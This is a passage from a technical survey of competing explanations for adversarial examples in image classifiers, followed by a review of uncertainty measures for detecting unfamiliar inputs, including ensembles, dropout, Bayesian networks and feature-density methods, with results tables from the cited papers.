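Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that the network's answer changes so close to the surface of natural images because of how training moves the decision boundary, where the answer switches from one class to another. Early in training, the boundary moves close to the surface and stays there. Training then makes shallow dimples in the boundary, so that it passes just below images of one class and just above those of the other.

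Such dimples are easier to learn than a wall that winds between the classes. Because no training image lies above or below the surface, training does not penalize the network's answers there. The network can therefore make its scores change very steeply in those directions, which lets shallow dimples separate neighbouring images. A tiny step off the surface can then cross the boundary. This also explains why the change that turns a cat into "guacamole" looks like noise rather than faint guacamole, since it runs perpendicular to the direction in which real guacamole images lie. Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in a plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions.

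On this account, adversarial errors come from gaps in the training data, but more natural images can't fill those gaps because they lie on the same surface as the existing ones. Similarly, a learner could discover Young's hidden bit only from an example at the other input.

### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, question whether anything is missing from the data. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Training favors whatever predicts the label, so the network learns to use these patterns too. An attacker can change them without people noticing.

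They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this tendency survives the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

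A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

Such features could fool even a perfectly informed classifier. Suppose, for example, that an image consists of two independent numbers. The first averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second number is harder to see but more reliable, because the two classes overlap less on it. The best possible classifier gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 40, and it is right 98.7% of the time.

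If an attacker can shift both numbers by up to 0.2, the classifier's accuracy falls to 7.6%. The attack changes a typical image from (1, 0.1) to (0.8, −0.1), and the classifier then assigns the wrong class a probability of 99.8%. A classifier that uses only the first number is right just 84.1% of the time on unaltered images, but its accuracy falls only to 78.8% under attack.

The better classifier already uses the exact distribution of the data, so more examples would not improve it. Among unaltered images, one with the numbers (0.8, −0.1) would almost always belong to the other class. But a person who can't see the second number would say the class hasn't changed.

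### A network trained on wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images with labels that look wrong to people. The experiment on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Take each training image, for example a cat, and choose a target class, for example "deer". Change the pixels slightly so that the network answers "deer". A person still sees a cat.
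3. Label the altered image "deer".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these altered and relabelled images only.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They chose the target class either at random for each image or by a fixed rule, such as always turning cats into "deer". They also repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test photographs.

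| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result is more surprising with the fixed rule. If every cat in the training set is labeled "deer", a network that relies on visible shape should call real cats "deer" and get almost nothing right. But the new network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the faint changes, and what it learned also worked on real cats, even though no training image that looked like a cat was labeled "cat".

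An adversarial change may add real evidence for the wrong class, which would challenge the missing-data account. In ordinary photographs, the faint pattern that the network links to "deer" would appear with deer, much as sky appears with aeroplanes. An attacker adds the pattern to an image that contains no deer. Training on more ordinary photographs could make the network rely on the pattern even more, because the pattern would still appear with deer in them.

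A second experiment suggests that the training data contributes to the vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues took a network trained to resist attacks and made a new training set that kept mainly the features this network used. A network trained on the new images in the ordinary way had considerable resistance to attack. When they made the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. The training method was the same in both cases, so it can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability.

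### What the replies changed

Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), one of several replies published that year in the online journal *Distill*, tested whether the altered images contained faint traces of visible features of the target class. A simple classifier that used only ten features known to be robust, trained on the randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 images, classified 23.5% of the test photographs correctly, so such traces may explain part of the 63.3%. When the labels followed the fixed rule instead, it got only 6.8% right, which is worse than guessing, so the traces don't explain the 43.7%.

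*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images have no adversarial changes. Wallace partly trained a network on CIFAR-10, kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these alone got 49.7% of the test images right. In another version, a network trained on MNIST labelled pictures of clothing as digits (a dress might be labelled "8"). A new network trained only on these pictures and labels got 91% of real MNIST digits right.

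Wallace argues that the wrong labels pass on to the second network what the first has learned, a process called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this is close to their own view. They argue that the first network can pass on only what it uses, and that the second does well on new photographs because what the first uses does predict the label.

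One of Wallace's examples weakens this answer. Wallace gave 32 random points random labels and trained a small network to fit them perfectly. A second network was trained only on adversarial versions of those points, each labelled incorrectly, yet it gave 23 of the original points their original labels. Random labels contain no real pattern, so adversarial changes can pass on a decision boundary that reflects only memorised data. However, the example doesn't involve new test data, and Ilyas and colleagues rely on success on new data.

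The most important reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), introduces an attack that fools one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random weights, still classify the image correctly. The perturbation should therefore contain no pattern that networks generally learn from the data. The table compares this attack with an ordinary one, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last two columns come from repeating the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule. Under "shifted labels", an answer counts as correct if it follows the rule, such as "deer" for a cat.

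| Attack | Also fools a newly trained network | Relabelled training, correct labels | Relabelled training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled its target network 98.6% of the time, but a new network trained on the resulting images learned almost nothing about the real classes. It relied on visible shape and labeled real cats "deer". Some adversarial errors are therefore quirks of a single network and contain no evidence that another network can use. Even with the ordinary attack, the new network followed visible shape more often than the faint pattern. This reversed when the attack instead limited the overall length of the change, with the new network choosing the correct label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3% of the time.

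Engstrom and colleagues accept that both kinds of error exist. They argue that removing the quirks won't be enough, because ordinary attacks also use patterns that predict the label. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between such patterns and attacks that work on several networks. Ilyas and colleagues had found that, among five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

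Nakkiran also built a problem in which flawed data clearly cause the errors. The images are nearly all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9. But when a large network was trained on 10,000 examples until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped almost every answer. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. According to Engstrom and colleagues, standard networks don't become vulnerable on this problem without wrong labels or overfitting, so cleaner data would remove the error.

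Another objection concerns the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Nakkiran points out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all the data but differs elsewhere. For example, a digit network could compute "looks like a 7" plus ten times the brightness of an always-black pixel. This sum counts as useful because it predicts MNIST labels as well as "looks like a 7" alone, and as non-robust because a small change to the pixel alters it. But the pixel provides no evidence about the digit. Ilyas and colleagues reply that such features would make the fixed-rule experiment fail, because the attack would change only the useless part and the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

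Shamir and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. In their picture, cats and deer lie on a level surface, and the first network's "cat" region is above its boundary. The boundary passes a distance $\epsilon$ below each cat and $\epsilon$ above each deer. The attack moves every cat down and every deer up by $2\epsilon$. The new network has to put the lowered cats in its "deer" region, so its boundary passes about $\epsilon$ above them. That is still $\epsilon$ below the real cats, so they fall in the "cat" region.

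In this picture, the vertical direction need not predict the label in ordinary photographs. Shamir and colleagues say that their account doesn't necessarily contradict the one based on features, and the relabelling result alone can't distinguish between them. It shows that the faint changes carry information about where the first network's boundary lies, but not whether natural images also contain that information.

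### Newer attempts to separate the explanations

Later work tends to find several causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that the faint patterns are often small pieces of larger, recognisable ones. It reports that attacks made on robust networks work better against other networks than attacks made on ordinary networks do. This supports the proposal because networks trained to resist attacks should be a poor source of the patterns if they were only statistical accidents of a dataset.

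A pattern can also predict the label for reasons unrelated to the object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether the patterns are real aspects of the world that people fail to perceive, or artefacts. An artefact of collecting or processing the photographs would also appear in the test set, so high test accuracy can't rule it out. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that the patterns are shortcuts that help only networks trained on labels.

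*Natural Jammers* shows that the patterns can mislead networks without an attacker. It identifies a set of unaltered test images on which networks trained to resist attacks do better than ordinary ones. A pattern can therefore be useful on average and still suggest the wrong class for some unaltered photographs.

Adversarial errors may also come from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so features share units and interfere with one another. An attacker can then change many unrelated features slightly and disturb the one that decides the answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this with toy models and an 18-layer image network, and concluded that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. If so, these errors come partly from the network's limited capacity, which more data wouldn't increase.

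*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the account by Ilyas and colleagues. It argues that a network trained to resist attacks drops its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. On artificial data, where the researchers chose in advance which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those. This is cleaner evidence than any result on photographs, where nobody has a list of the true features, but it doesn't show how common non-robust features are in natural images.

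*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that neither faint patterns nor missing data off the surface can fully explain adversarial errors. If faint patterns were the only cause, a network would only have to ignore them to be robust. The paper finds a broader change in robust networks, where the whole set of images they assign to one class varies in fewer directions. It also cites the finding by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial errors exist on the surface too, as evidence against the missing-data account. This second objection is weaker, because those errors behaved like ordinary test errors and became rarer with more data.

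### Fragile answers and uncertain answers

Whatever causes adversarial errors, a fragile prediction isn't the same as an uncertain one. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, define a prediction's robustness as the amount of epistemic uncertainty it could withstand before changing. They mix a classifier's learned probabilities with a growing share of other possible probabilities, and record the share at which some mixture first changes the prediction. This measures how wrong the learned probabilities could be without affecting the prediction, whereas measuring uncertainty means estimating how wrong they actually are.

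Detavernier and De Bock ranked predictions by uncertainty and by robustness on tables of medical, financial and other data, then rejected the least reliable predictions first. They scored each ranking by the accuracy on the remaining cases, averaged over all rejection rates. On breast cancer data, uncertainty scored 0.9968, robustness 0.9961 and a combination of the two 0.9978. Uncertainty did better on some datasets and robustness on others, while the combination usually came first or a close second. They conclude that the two measures are complementary and that neither can replace the other. However, they used simple classifiers that treat the features as independent within each class, and they distinguish their robustness measure from adversarial robustness. The results therefore support the conceptual distinction between uncertainty and robustness more than any claim about image networks.

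Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a related idea on images. They applied six mild changes, including blur, a small rotation and JPEG compression, and measured how much the network's answer and confidence changed. They prove that such a change can flip the answer only if

$$\text{lead} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

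where the lead is the gap between the top two class scores and $\Delta$ is the change in all the scores. The original output already contains the lead, so consistency can add information only through the size of $\Delta$. On unaltered images it added almost nothing. Among images with similar leads, the size of $\Delta$ predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, and confidence alone was the better guide to mistakes.

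The result was different for attacked images. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, consistency separated attacked images from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while confidence scored 0.37. An AUROC below 0.5 means that attacked images tended to receive higher confidence than unaltered ones, even though their answers were often fragile.

### What a better-informed network would do

Each explanation makes a different prediction about what a network would gain from two kinds of extra data.

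| Explanation | More ordinary images | Altered images with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rare pockets | Little gain, because such images almost never turn up | Fixes only the pockets that somebody finds |
| Many small effects | Little gain | Helps if the network can keep its scores flat around each image |
| Leaving the surface | Fewer errors on the surface, little change off it | Pushes the boundary further from the surface |
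| Patterns people don't use | The network relies on them as much as before, or more | The network drops the patterns and may lose accuracy |
| Memorised wrong labels | Cleaner labels remove the cause | Not needed if the labels are clean |

Stutz and colleagues found that adding ordinary training images barely reduced the success of ordinary attacks, which fits the first four rows. Training on altered images would help under several of the explanations, so its success doesn't show which of them is correct.

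The effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy is more informative. If the faint patterns are real evidence, a network that ignores them should do worse on unaltered images, as in the example with two numbers. Shamir and colleagues also expect lower accuracy, but because deeper dimples make the boundary bend more sharply. The results are mixed. Training on altered digits reduced the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network on ordinary MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Similar training raised the loss of Rothberg and colleagues' networks on ordinary images, more so on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Photographs may contain more faint but useful patterns than digits do, though neither experiment tested this.

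The explanations also differ on confidence. If the problem is a lack of data off the surface, a network that can detect that lack should be less confident there, even if it can't find the right answer. Goodfellow and colleagues' radial-basis network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits.

If the attack adds a pattern that really predicts the wrong class, full knowledge of the data doesn't make a classifier uncertain. The best classifier in the two-number example assigned 99.8% probability to the wrong class. To avoid that error, it would need information about which patterns people disregard, which ordinary labelled photographs don't contain.

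## Which measures of uncertainty notice an unfamiliar input?

Most unfamiliar images come from ordinary use rather than from an attacker. Someone writes ٦ on a form, a scanner leaves grey specks in the margin, or a camera photographs an animal that isn't on the classifier's list. A single network's confidence is low for many such images, but it was exactly 1 for some Omniglot characters. To find a better warning, researchers have measured how much the predictions from several sets of weights disagree, and how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images.

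### Several networks instead of one

An ensemble flags an image when its members give different answers. Given a picture of a shoe, one digit classifier in the ensemble might assign high probability to "2" and another to "8".

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proves that when disagreement among an ensemble's members identifies unfamiliar inputs, a single network's entropy can't be relied on to identify them too. An ensemble's total uncertainty is the sum of its members' disagreement and their average entropy. If the total is the same for two images but the members disagree more about one of them, their average entropy must be lower for that image. At least one member must therefore be more certain about that image than about the other.

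In the earlier example with two networks, the total uncertainty was 1 bit whether they gave probability 0.99 to opposite classes or both answered (0.5, 0.5). If the first case is the shoe and the second is a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, each network is far more certain about the shoe than about the digit. A user who had only one network and rejected uncertain inputs would reject the digit and accept the shoe.

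Mukhoti and colleagues saw this with Dirty-MNIST, a version of MNIST with extra digits that have several plausible labels. A single network's entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, but for pictures of clothing it ranged from low to high.

The choice of uncertainty measure matters when people decide which images to label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and repeatedly added the five images with the highest measured uncertainty. Choosing by a single network's entropy took 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy. With an ensemble of three networks, choosing by total entropy took 185 labels and choosing by disagreement took 155. They then used a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. Choosing by disagreement did much better there than choosing by the single network's entropy, which peaked at 50% accuracy, probably because it kept selecting ambiguous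 digits that taught the network little.

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble won't reveal an unfamiliar input if they all make the same mistake, as they might by reading ٦ as a 7. An ensemble of five networks also takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network.

### Dropout at test time

Dropout can produce several predictions with less computation than training several networks. During training, it switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each step, which discourages the network from depending on any one of them. If dropout stays on after training, the same image gives a slightly different output on each pass through the network. Twenty or thirty passes then serve as a rough ensemble. Because the passes all use the same trained weights, their outputs are likely to differ less than those of separately trained networks.

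Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, tested dropout on a network trained only on zeros and ones. They mixed an image $x^0$ of a zero with an image $x^1$ of a one:

$$x = t\,x^1 + (1-t)\,x^0$$

At $t = 0.5$ the two digits lie faintly on top of each other. At $t = 2$ the image is the digit one at double strength with the zero subtracted. Uncertainty was high near $t = 0.5$, as it should be, but the dropout network and two Bayesian neural networks were confident when $t$ was below 0 or above 1.

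A simpler test with two clusters of points in a plane suggests why. Both kinds of network were uncertain mainly near the boundary between the classes. They became more certain farther from it, even where there were no training points.

A Gaussian process did flag the extrapolated images. This older method predicts from an image's similarity to the stored training images, and Liu and colleagues prove that its uncertainty is high when all those similarities are low. It therefore behaves much like the radial-basis network, whose scores fall with distance. However, it is too slow for most large image datasets.

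The extrapolated images are an extreme test, because at $t = 2$ pixel values can range from −1 to 2. Dropout did detect the digits 2 to 9, which are more realistic unfamiliar inputs for a network trained only on zeros and ones. A CIFAR-10 network with dropout was less overconfident about CIFAR-100 photographs than the same network without it, but it still classified many of them confidently.

### A Bayesian network and the always-black pixel

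Dropout and ensembles are often described as approximations to a Bayesian neural network. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) came as close as anyone had to testing a real one. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weight settings in proportion to their true probability if it runs for long enough. For CIFAR-10, this took as much computing as 60 million passes through the training set.

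The resulting network detected unfamiliar photographs slightly better than an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. Its AUROC was 0.881 for house numbers and 0.857 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble on both. It was also about 5 points more accurate than an ordinary network on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. But on heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, which people could still recognise, it got 44% right, while the ordinary network got 69%.

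A follow-up by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traces the problem to weights that the training data don't constrain. The always-black pixel is the simplest case. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a weight setting by how well that setting fits the data. The weight $w$ on an always-black pixel is multiplied by 0 in every training image, so its value has no effect on the fit. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights $W'$, then

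$$p(w, W' \mid D) = p(w)\; p(W' \mid D)$$

After 60,000 training images, the distribution of $w$ is still exactly the prior, so each sampled network has a random value for $w$. Ordinary training with weight decay instead searches for the most probable setting of the weights. The usual bell-shaped prior is highest at zero, so this training pushes $w$ to zero.

Neither treatment matters until something brightens the pixel. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 for their digit networks. With 300 always-black pixels and random specks of size 0.3, the typical shift in a hidden unit's sum is

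$$\sqrt{300} \times 0.3 \times 0.1 \approx 0.52$$

That is nearly three times the 0.19 from the usual random starting weights. If the weights are zero, the shift is zero too.

If a Bayesian model is linear in its weights, the random effects cancel when it averages its predictions, so the average stays the same and only the spread around it grows. The effects need not cancel in a ReLU network, which isn't linear in its weights. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if a pixel that was always black in training becomes bright enough, a sampled network's answer typically depends only on its random weights and not on the rest of the image.

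The argument extends to any weighted combination of pixels that has the same value in every training image or, in a convolutional network, to combinations that never vary across the small patches the filters process. When Izmailov and colleagues checked this on MNIST, the Bayesian network's weights had almost exactly the spread of the prior in directions where the training images hardly varied, while the ordinary network's weights were near zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt the Bayesian network but hardly affected the ordinary one. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

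The table shows the percent accuracy of fully connected networks on MNIST. The last column gives results for a common approximation that assigns each weight its own independent distribution.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Bayesian, sampled | Bayesian, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 43.2 | 62.5 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
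| Brightened | 50.6 | 22.3 | 68.9 |
| Striped | 34.1 | 34.8 | 47.7 |
| Outlines only | 68.0 | 63.3 | 70.0 |

The approximation does better than careful sampling on every altered set, most clearly on noise and brightening. It can't easily represent a combination of weights that is free to vary while the individual weights are constrained, and this inexactness lets it avoid part of the problem.

Convolutional networks had the largest failures. On brightened and foggy digits, a Bayesian network with a heavier-tailed prior was no more accurate than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. The ensemble's members have near-zero weights in the directions that the training data doesn't constrain, so averaging them adds no random weights there.

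Without weight decay, an ordinary network keeps its starting weights in those directions, and it stays fairly robust only because programmers usually make those weights small. When Izmailov and colleagues used larger starting weights, accuracy fell on most kinds of altered digits.

### Changing the prior

If the prior causes the trouble, a different prior might fix it. Izmailov and colleagues propose one for the first layer that follows the variation in the training images:

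$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Weights can be large in directions where the images vary a lot. The weights on an always-black pixel have a variance of only $\epsilon$, so their sampled values stay close to zero.

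With this prior, the fully connected MNIST network and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network became more accurate on every type of altered image, and competitive with ensembles. A convolutional MNIST network improved unevenly. Its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, but barely improved on brightened and foggy digits.

Brightening adds roughly the same amount $c$ to every pixel, which changes a filter's output by roughly $c$ times the sum of its weights. If that change is large and negative, every ReLU unit fed by the filter outputs zero and the information is lost. A second prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, greatly improved accuracy on both fog and brightening. Izmailov and colleagues designed this prior for a specific kind of change, so another kind may well need another prior.

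The covariance prior also doesn't help with misleading patterns. In one experiment, ten pixels revealed the class in the training digits but not in the test digits. The prior lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. Those pixels varied a lot in the training data, so the prior allowed large weights on them.

### Is the Bayesian network wrong, or rightly uncertain?

The original Bayesian network can reasonably be defended. No training image shows what a bright corner pixel means, so perhaps a network should become unsure when one appears. The ordinary network's output stays the same, which is correct if the pixel is a speck of dirt, but the training data contain no evidence that such a pixel can be ignored. If a mark in the corner changed the digit's meaning, the ordinary network would be confidently wrong.

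If this defence is right, the Bayesian network should become less confident as it becomes less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues checked two measures that reflect this on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class, and expected calibration error is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

On average, the standard Bayesian network did better than a single ordinary network on both measures, but it did much worse than an ensemble when the corruption was strong. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, and on those with the most impulse noise (pixels replaced at random by black or white), it was worse than even the single network on both. The defence therefore has some support across corruptions as a whole, but it fails for pixelation, where the loss of accuracy was striking.

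Izmailov and colleagues also argue that a good measure of uncertainty shouldn't be high for an image that is only slightly unusual and still easy to recognise. That seems right for specks on a form. A prior with the same spread for every weight leaves out people's knowledge that a speck in the margin doesn't turn a 7 into a 3. The calculation follows correctly from this prior, but the prior is a poor description of what people believe about handwriting. The covariance prior describes those beliefs better, although it also rests on an assumption that the training images can't test.

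Bayesian uncertainty may still be good for detection, because a network can be badly calibrated on altered images and still rank them as less certain than ordinary ones. The sampled network's AUROCs for house numbers and CIFAR-100 were slightly higher than the ensemble's.

### Distance between features

A weight of zero keeps a speck from changing the answer, but it also removes every trace of the speck from the network's later layers. A detector that inspects only those layers will therefore miss it.

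Such detectors use the features that enter the last layer of a trained network. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features $z$ to the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$d(x) = \min_c\; (z - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z - \mu_c)$$

In this formula $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features, so the score allows for how much each feature normally varies. A deviation of 2 counts as 16 if the feature typically varies by 0.5, but only as 0.25 if it typically varies by 4. In the comparison with the sampled Bayesian network, this method had the highest AUROCs, 0.991 for house numbers and 0.882 for CIFAR-100. But Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the original version needed examples of unfamiliar images for tuning.

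Distances between features are useful only if unfamiliar images have unfamiliar features. Training doesn't require a classifier to preserve differences that don't help separate its own classes, so it may map an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one. This is called feature collapse. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Fur is enough to tell a cat from a vehicle, and dogs have fur too. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of just 0.537.

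Mukhoti and colleagues try to prevent collapse by requiring the features to keep some record of the distance between images. For any two images, the distance between their features must satisfy

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower limit stops the network from mapping different images to the same point, and the upper limit stops tiny changes to an image from having huge effects. Residual connections and spectral normalisation encourage both. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes $x + g(x)$. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, which limits how much $g$ can stretch a difference. If $g$ stretches differences by at most a factor $c < 1$, the full layer multiplies every distance by a factor between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$.

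This guarantee is weak in a deep network. With $c = 0.5$, a distance could shrink to a thousandth of its original size after ten layers. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a version with $c = 1$, for which the lower limit is zero. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

After training, the method works as follows:

1. Pass all the training images through the network and record their features.
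2. For each class, calculate the average and the covariance of the features, which together define a bell-shaped distribution.
3. For a new image, add up the densities of all these distributions at its features, weighted by how common each class is.
4. If the total density is low, treat the image as unfamiliar and distrust the answer.
5. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities to judge whether the image is ambiguous.

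Softmax probabilities can show that an input is ambiguous between known classes, while feature density can show that it is unlike the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a single Gaussian mixture model generally can't be the best choice for both purposes.

The table compares this method with others by AUROC, averaged over 25 runs, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

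| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Five networks, total entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Five networks, disagreement | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| One network, feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |

Feature density matches the ensemble while using only one network. When used to choose which digits to label, it reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels. In the pool full of ambiguous digits, it reached 70% with 240 labels, and the single network's entropy never came close to that accuracy. But how well feature density works depends on the network's design. On Dirty-MNIST, two older networks without residual connections gave clothing and digits overlapping densities.

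Results are much weaker on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside the classifier's categories. Its makers selected the photographs because an ordinary ImageNet classifier was confident about them. With a standard residual network, softmax entropy scored 0.507, ensemble disagreement 0.555 and feature density 0.594. A wider network gave the best density result, 0.632.

Other papers also address feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) argues that compressing features into fewer dimensions makes collapse more likely, and extends spectral normalisation to batch normalisation layers, which can also stretch distances. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that spectral normalisation works only for networks with residual layers. *Probabilistic Skip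 Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes collapse as a challenge for single-network methods.

Normalisation preserves distances between images as measured in pixels. A dog and a cat in the same pose may be closer in pixels than two cats in different poses, so no amount of normalisation ensures that dogs end up far from cats.

### Uncertainty that disappears in large networks

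If epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, it should fall as the training set grows. One might also expect it to rise with network size, since a larger network can fit the same images in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested both expectations in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, with ensembles of ten networks and with dropout.

On MNIST, measured disagreement did fall as the training set grew, but for a training set of fixed size, it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low in large networks trained on few images, where it was expected to peak; this is the "hole" in the paper's title. An ensemble of ten residual networks showed a related effect. Below about 1,000 training images, adding images raised its measured uncertainty, and the measure hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

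The larger networks were also more accurate, which may justify part of the fall in disagreement about familiar images. The results for unfamiliar images are harder to justify. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers sometimes produced less disagreement than CIFAR-10's own test photographs, which pushed the AUROC below 0.5. This happened with large networks trained on little data and with small networks trained on a lot of data. Fellaji and Pennerath don't have an explanation for either case.

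Detection did work well for large networks with plenty of training data, which are more common in practice. The experiments also used mostly simple, fully connected networks, so they don't show how large the effect is in modern vision models. Still, low measured uncertainty isn't evidence that a network has learned much if it also appears in networks trained on very little data.

### Can the measures tell ignorance from ambiguity?

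The entropy split gives one number for ambiguity and one for ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues questioned on theoretical grounds whether those labels fit. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh later examined whether the two numbers differ in practice in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They reimplemented nineteen methods and tested them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

Twelve of the methods give each image one score for ambiguity and another for ignorance. Images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. The rank correlation between the two scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

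Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet and so the networks have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues used a related way of splitting the uncertainty and estimated this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 at most. The rest seems to come from the methods.

They then tested how well the measures detect unfamiliar images, using ImageNet photographs with mild corruption that reduced accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis distance did best, but it had been tuned on corruptions of the same strength, and it lost its advantage when they made the corruption one step stronger. The feature-density method of Mukhoti and colleagues came last, with an AUROC of 0.675.

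That last result seems to conflict with Mukhoti and colleagues' finding that their method did better than other single-network methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. The datasets and networks differ, so both findings can be right. But a method that ranks near the top on one benchmark and at the bottom on another needs testing on the kind of image its user expects.

Other scores from an ensemble or a Bayesian method often worked better than disagreement. Among these methods, a network with one shared body and several output layers was the best at detecting corruption. But when Mucsányi and colleagues replaced its best score with the one meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, it did only about as well as an ordinary network.

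Combining scores from different methods was more promising. The Mahalanobis distance had almost no relation to how much human labellers disagreed about a photograph, so ambiguity didn't distort it. An ordinary network's uncertainty partly tracked that disagreement. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.15, so together they come closer to separating ignorance from ambiguity than the entropy split does.

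### Do classifier scores answer the right question?

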